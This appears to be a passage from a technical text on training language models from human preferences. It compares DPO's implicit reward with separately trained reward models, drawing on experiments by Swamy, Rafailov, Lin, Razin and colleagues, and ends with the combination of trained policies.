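Swamy and colleagues found that training a separate reward model can beat ordinary DPO even when both methods start from the same network and the same data. This gap should disappear if matched model classes make the two methods equivalent. In their experiments, Pythia models summarized Reddit posts. They built the reward model by adding a single linear layer to the fine-tuned checkpoint that DPO started from, and trained it on the same comparisons. To avoid comparing two optimizers, they also used DPO for the second stage. The policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as judge, this online version beat ordinary DPO with the same number of gradient steps. It also improved a policy that DPO had already trained, without any further human labels.

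This is surprising, because the reward model saw nothing that DPO had not seen. Its scores on new summaries are guesses based on the old comparisons, so they can't add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues went through several other explanations and found each one insufficient by itself:

- The penalty for leaving the reference model was the same in both versions, so weaker regularization in DPO can't account for this gap.
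- If extra samples merely made the optimization easier, then labeling more of them should help. Adding prompts that nearly tripled the training set barely changed the win rate.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. When all the comparisons came from the fine-tuned model's own summaries, the online version only matched DPO from the same starting point, but it still improved a policy that DPO had already trained.
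- Reward models might generalize better to unfamiliar text. They did, but they also predicted held-out comparisons of the familiar kind more accurately, which leaves the cause unexplained.

In that last test, a reward model that scores the whole response did best. A model that adds up token log-probabilities did worse, and subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities, as DPO does, made it worse still. This suggests a simpler explanation than the one Swamy and colleagues adopt, which is that the experiment may fall outside the theorem's main assumption, because two networks with the same body and different outputs need not represent the same rewards. The gap would then be one of the unequal-class cases that Shi, Song and colleagues describe.

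Swamy and colleagues argue instead that the difference comes from what each method has to search through. For many problems, judging an answer is easier than producing one, which they call a generation-verification gap. Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions from few examples, even when they can represent complicated ones. The first stage of RLHF therefore tends to learn a simple reward, and the second stage finds the best policy for that reward, however complicated. DPO fits the complicated policy directly, so it does not benefit from the simplicity of the underlying reward. Shi, Song and colleagues' sparse reward is an example, where k measures how simple the reward is.

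A theorem makes the claim precise for RLHF that fits a reward to the comparisons from any restricted set of simple rewards. RLHF returns the best-fitting policy among those optimal for simple rewards, provided that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the fitted reward and that the best-fitting policy has an implicit reward in the restricted set. RLHF thus does the same maximum-likelihood fit as DPO, but over a much smaller set of policies. Swamy and colleagues know of no convenient way to impose that restriction on DPO, other than fitting the simple reward first and then optimizing a policy for it.

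## Experiments that test the derivation

Testing whether DPO optimizes the RLHF objective in practice requires a task whose true reward is known. In the sentiment task of Rafailov and colleagues, the true reward is a classifier's score, because that classifier labeled all the pairs of film-review continuations. The reference model was GPT-2 large fine-tuned on IMDb reviews, and each prompt was the first two to eight tokens of a review.

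### Reward against KL on the sentiment task

DPO and ordinary PPO learned from the same pairs, PPO through a reward model that also started from GPT-2 large. A third method, PPO-GT, received the classifier's own scores during training, so errors in a reward model could not affect it. The experiment had 22 runs, each with a different setting for how far the policy could move from the reference model. After every 100 training steps, Rafailov and colleagues measured the policy's average classifier score and its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned a higher reward than every other method, including PPO-GT, at every level of divergence.

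The gap between DPO and PPO-GT measures how badly PPO optimized. It can't mean that DPO has a better objective, because for a given KL divergence, no policy earns more reward than the optimal policy for the matching β, which PPO-GT is trained to reach using the true reward. If that optimization had succeeded, DPO could at best have tied with PPO-GT. Rafailov and colleagues also present the gap as evidence about the quality of the optimization.

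The experiment also doesn't show how close DPO came to the optimum, because the plot has no curve for the optimal policies. A rough calculation suggests that both DPO and PPO were far from it. If a fraction p of the reference model's continuations are clearly positive, a policy that gives only those, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from the reference model. PPO's smallest target, a divergence of 3, allows such a policy if one continuation in 20 is positive, and its largest, 12, allows one if only one in 163,000 is. Unless positive continuations were very rare, an optimal policy would have reached nearly the maximum reward with less divergence than the smallest target.

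The labels also departed from the theorem's assumptions, because the response the classifier preferred always won, so β did not determine a particular optimal policy. A direct test would draw labels at Bradley-Terry rates from a known reward and compare the trained policy with π* at the same β. Ji and colleagues came close to this when they estimated how DPO and EXO changed the probabilities of sampled responses.

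### The summarization result

Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and with PPO, and asked GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable token, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons and PPO's did in 57%. Human raters who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

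The result of a comparison like this depends on the reward model's quality, PPO's tuning and the choice of loss, so it can't test any one step of the derivation. It also hasn't held up as a general rule. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites two 2024 studies in which carefully tuned PPO with fresh samples matched or beat DPO on difficult tasks. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO generalizes to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward function. Later experiments addressed this by testing the implicit reward.

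### The trained policy as a reward model

With unlimited comparisons that link all the responses, the implicit reward and an unrestricted explicit reward model are the same up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Any difference in how well they predict new comparisons must come from limited data, limited coverage or the network. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) measured that difference in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained three language models on each of three preference datasets, once as an explicit reward model and once with DPO at β = 0.03. They counted how often each reward ranked the chosen response above the rejected one, on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three training datasets.

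| Model | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

On familiar data, neither the explicit nor the implicit reward model had a consistent advantage. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model did better in more than 90% of the comparisons. Two further settings separately tested new prompts (news articles instead of Reddit posts) and new responses to familiar prompts, and the implicit model was less accurate in both. Over all five settings, its accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

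There were exceptions. After Gemma-2B was trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, its implicit reward scored 60.1% on the RewardBench test collection and its explicit reward scored 56.3%. After training on Anthropic's dialogues, the explicit reward did better, scoring 68.5% to the implicit reward's 61.6%.

These figures fit the coverage condition, since the two methods agree where the data determine the reward and extrapolate differently where they don't. Accuracy is a weak test of the derivation, though, because it depends only on which of two rewards is larger, while the optimal policy depends on the size of the gap between them. An implicit reward can correctly rank C above A even when the policy's odds of C against A are far too high or too low.

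Lin and colleagues also tested whether the difference affects the final policies. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO, had it write eight responses to each new prompt, and used one of the two rewards to pick the best and worst for another round of DPO. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.09% before these rounds. Two rounds raised it to 13.86% with the explicit reward and to 11.13% with the implicit one. The implicit reward was therefore somewhat useful for labeling new responses, but much less so than a separate network trained on the same comparisons.

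### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tried to find the cause. They trained both kinds of reward from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same loss and the same 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Both kinds reached more than 99% accuracy on the training pairs, so the cause can't be the kind of misfit that AuxDPO repairs. The tests included the original held-out pairs, the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had reworded or translated both responses, and pairs about mathematics and code. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models and three runs of each.

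| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Reworded | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4 | 83.0 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes of wording but do as well or better when the subject changes. The table supports the first claim less clearly than it seems to, because rewording the pairs barely changes the explicit model's lead (from 10.6 points to 10.8) and translating them shrinks it. Razin and colleagues reply that the held-out pairs already differ from the training pairs mainly in wording, so wording also explains the gap on the original pairs.

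A second experiment gives stronger evidence. After training on mathematical solutions from RewardMATH, the explicit and implicit reward models both scored about 97% on held-out pairs from the same source. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which Razin and colleagues treat as differing from the training pairs in wording, the explicit model scored 98.8% and the implicit one 51.5%, barely better than guessing. The implicit model trained on general chat had done better on those pairs, scoring 73.7%. This is hard to explain unless the implicit reward had learned something specific to the text of its training solutions.

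The advantage of implicit rewards on new subjects comes mainly from the code and RewardBench mathematics pairs. After training on mathematics, both kinds of reward scored between 43% and 49% on the chat pairs, which is no better than chance, so the near-tie there is little evidence about either.

The two studies also found gaps of different sizes on familiar data. On UltraFeedback, the explicit reward model led by an average of 1.7 points in the study by Lin and colleagues, who trained on roughly 100,000 pairs, and by 10.6 points in the study by Razin and colleagues, who used 2,000. The studies also used different models and values of β, but the larger gap with fewer pairs fits the GPT-2 experiment by Shi, Song and colleagues, in which the reward model's advantage grew as the sample shrank.

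*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, tests the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model, Tulu 3 8B, by scoring responses with the log-ratio. This reward ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, against 70.0% for the best explicit reward model of similar size that the benchmark tested. The models were trained on different data, however, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the form of the reward.

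### How a training step spreads to other responses

Razin and colleagues explain the gap by working out how one training step on a pair changes the reward of a response that isn't in the pair. An explicit reward model turns the prompt and response into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that summarizes the text, and takes a weighted sum of those numbers. If training changes only the weights of that sum, the reward of a new response changes in proportion to

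h_new · ( h_w − h_l )

where h_w and h_l are the representations of the chosen and rejected responses. The new response gains reward if its representation is more aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. Since representations capture much of a text's meaning, a paraphrase of the chosen response usually gains too, even if it shares no words with the original.

For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in a training response. Each pairing contributes the product of the representations at those two positions, multiplied by a coefficient:

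ρ = [1 if the tokens match, else 0] − π(new token | training context) − π(training token | new context) + Σ_v π(v | new context) · π(v | training context)

The coefficient is positive if the tokens match. If they differ, it can be negative, and it tends to be negative when each token would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

Suppose a model gives the one-word answers "yes", "no", "certainly" and "nope" with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a training pair prefers "yes" to "no". The coefficient of "certainly" is −0.3 with "yes" and −0.2 with "no", so the net effect on its reward is −0.1. For "nope" the coefficients are −0.2 and −0.1, so the net effect is also −0.1. Both words lose the same amount of reward because the step changes only the scores of "yes" and "no". If it raises the score of "yes" by 1 and lowers that of "no" by 1, the probability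 of "certainly" falls to 0.134 and that of "nope" to 0.067, so their ratio is still two to one. The step increases the implicit reward of "yes" relative to "no" but leaves the difference in reward between "certainly" and "nope" unchanged.

Razin and colleagues prove the general version for fixed representations and one-token responses. In that setting, the implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate on pairs of tokens absent from the training data, however long training lasts. The explicit reward eventually ranks a pair correctly if the best separating direction in the training representations does. In the coverage example with three responses, B's own score likewise did not change when annotators compared only A and C. Both rewards would be right with full coverage, so the proof concerns how each model scores responses that annotators didn't compare.

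Real responses are longer and training also changes the representations, so Razin and colleagues tested the prediction on four small models. The prompts were 80 statements to agree or disagree with. In each training pair, the preferred response agreed, using one of four fixed wordings, and the rejected response disagreed, using one of four others. Both the explicit and the implicit reward ranked all the original responses correctly. On new wordings, the explicit reward was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time.

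A score of 2% is much worse than the 50% in the theorem, and the choice of words may explain why. Half of the disagreeing training responses begin with "My", so training lowers the probability of that opening. This reduces the implicit reward of the agreeing responses in the new wordings, which all begin with "My". The disagreeing responses in the new wordings begin with "I", which opens none of the training responses. The test confirms that the implicit reward follows surface wording, but different paraphrases might have given a much higher score.

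Razin and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the gap. The implicit reward adds up terms from every token, including early ones that don't yet reflect the whole response, and it subtracts the reference model's log-probability. The gap remained when they trained explicit rewards on the representations of all the tokens, and when they trained implicit rewards without the reference model.

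### Judging an answer without being able to write it

A rival explanation is based on DPO's use of one network as both policy and reward model. To give correct answers a high reward, the policy has to raise their probability, so it seemingly has to learn to produce them, while an explicit reward model only has to recognize them. If producing is harder than recognizing, the implicit reward should be worse. Razin and colleagues argue against this explanation with a theorem and an experiment. Swamy and colleagues had made a separate claim, that the gap between generating and verifying explains why two-stage training produces better policies. Razin and colleagues allow that this claim may be right.

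The theorem considers a reward that scores every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one. The optimal policy for a reward of δ for correct answers and 0 for all others has such an implicit reward, but it gives correct answers at most exp(δ/β) times as often as the reference model does. If the reference model almost never gives a correct answer, this policy may almost never give one either.

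If every correct answer has a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one, the ratio π/π_ref is at least exp(δ/β) times as large for any correct answer as for any incorrect one. The policy's odds of answering correctly are then at least exp(δ/β) times the reference model's. Whether the ability to judge answers requires the ability to generate correct ones therefore depends on β. Suppose the reference model is right once in 181,440 answers and the reward gap is log 4, so that a correct answer beats an incorrect one 80% of the time. At β = 0.5 the factor is 16, and the policy must be right at least about once in 11,000 answers. At β = 0.1 the factor is about a million, and the policy must be right at least about 85% of the time.

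The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Each prompt described a network of ten points with at least one such cycle. The chosen response was a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response was an ordering of the points that didn't form one. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on 1,000 such pairs, starting from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They set β to 0.01 and ran each training three times.

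| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy on 200 test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

To test generation, they sampled one response for each of the 1,200 prompts. None of the three runs produced a correct cycle, so the true success rate is probably below one in 1,000. The model could still have improved greatly over the starting model. Only 20 of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten points trace a given cycle, or one in 181,440, so a model could have become 100 times better than random guessing without producing a correct cycle in this test.

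The result shows that an implicit reward can be accurate even when its policy is useless, but the theorem probably doesn't explain why. At β = 0.01, a reward lead of 0.14 over every incorrect answer multiplies the odds of a correct one by about a million. The test pairs contain only complete lists of the ten points, so accuracy on them doesn't measure how the reward ranks other texts. The network can rank cycles above other orders while giving nearly all its probability to text that isn't a complete list. For the same reason, C could stay rare in the coverage example while the loss on C against A fell close to zero. The starting model may also have been far less likely than random guessing to list the points at all, in which case even a large factor would leave correct cycles rare.

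The derivation connects the network's two roles, ranking responses and generating them, through the formula for π*, which involves every response to a prompt. The loss and the accuracy test involve only the responses in the data, so high accuracy is evidence that the network ranks pairs like those in the data well, but little evidence that it generates good responses. A developer also can't infer from a policy's good answers that its log-ratios will rank new responses well. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with repeated DPO, for example, the trained model was good enough to be the starting point for further training, but a separate reward model was better for choosing what it should learn next.

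*LaSeR* (2025), a paper on models that check their own reasoning, notes that training a model to judge answers by fitting its implicit reward directly to a true score, while ignoring Z(x), makes it worse at generating them. QRPO avoids this problem by choosing a reward whose Z(x) is known. *LaSeR* instead trains the model to judge an answer from its prediction after the last token, which ordinary generation doesn't use.

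### Combining trained policies

The formula for π* makes another prediction that researchers can test on trained networks. If several policies are optimal for different rewards with the same β and reference model, the optimal policy for a weighted sum of those rewards is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ∏_i ( π_i(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )^(w_i)

where w_i is the weight of reward i. In the three-response example, split the rewards 0, log 2 and log 4 into one reward that gives only B its log 2 and another that gives only C its log 4. At β = 0.5 the two optimal policies and their combination are as follows.

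| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for B's reward only | 0.263 | 0.632 | 0.105 |
| Optimal for C's reward only | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Combined by the formula | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.653 |

The last row is π* for the original rewards, and getting it required no further training. *PoEM* (2026) uses this rule to predict what training on a new reward would produce. It estimates the weights by linear regression on a small set of scored responses, then mixes the log-probabilities of the existing policies during generation. The tests covered models trained with DPO, PPO and GRPO, on tasks including mathematical reasoning and tool use.

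Trained policies depart from the formula. If every policy were exactly optimal, β times its log-ratio would equal its reward up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. With those shifts removed, the log-ratios would vary in as many independent directions as the rewards. *PoEM* found that they vary in fewer. Training on quite different rewards moved the policies in partly the same directions, which would happen if the networks can't represent the separate optima or if training stopped before reaching them. The mixture can therefore sometimes match a policy trained on a new reward even when that reward isn't a weighted sum of the old ones, a case the formula doesn't cover.
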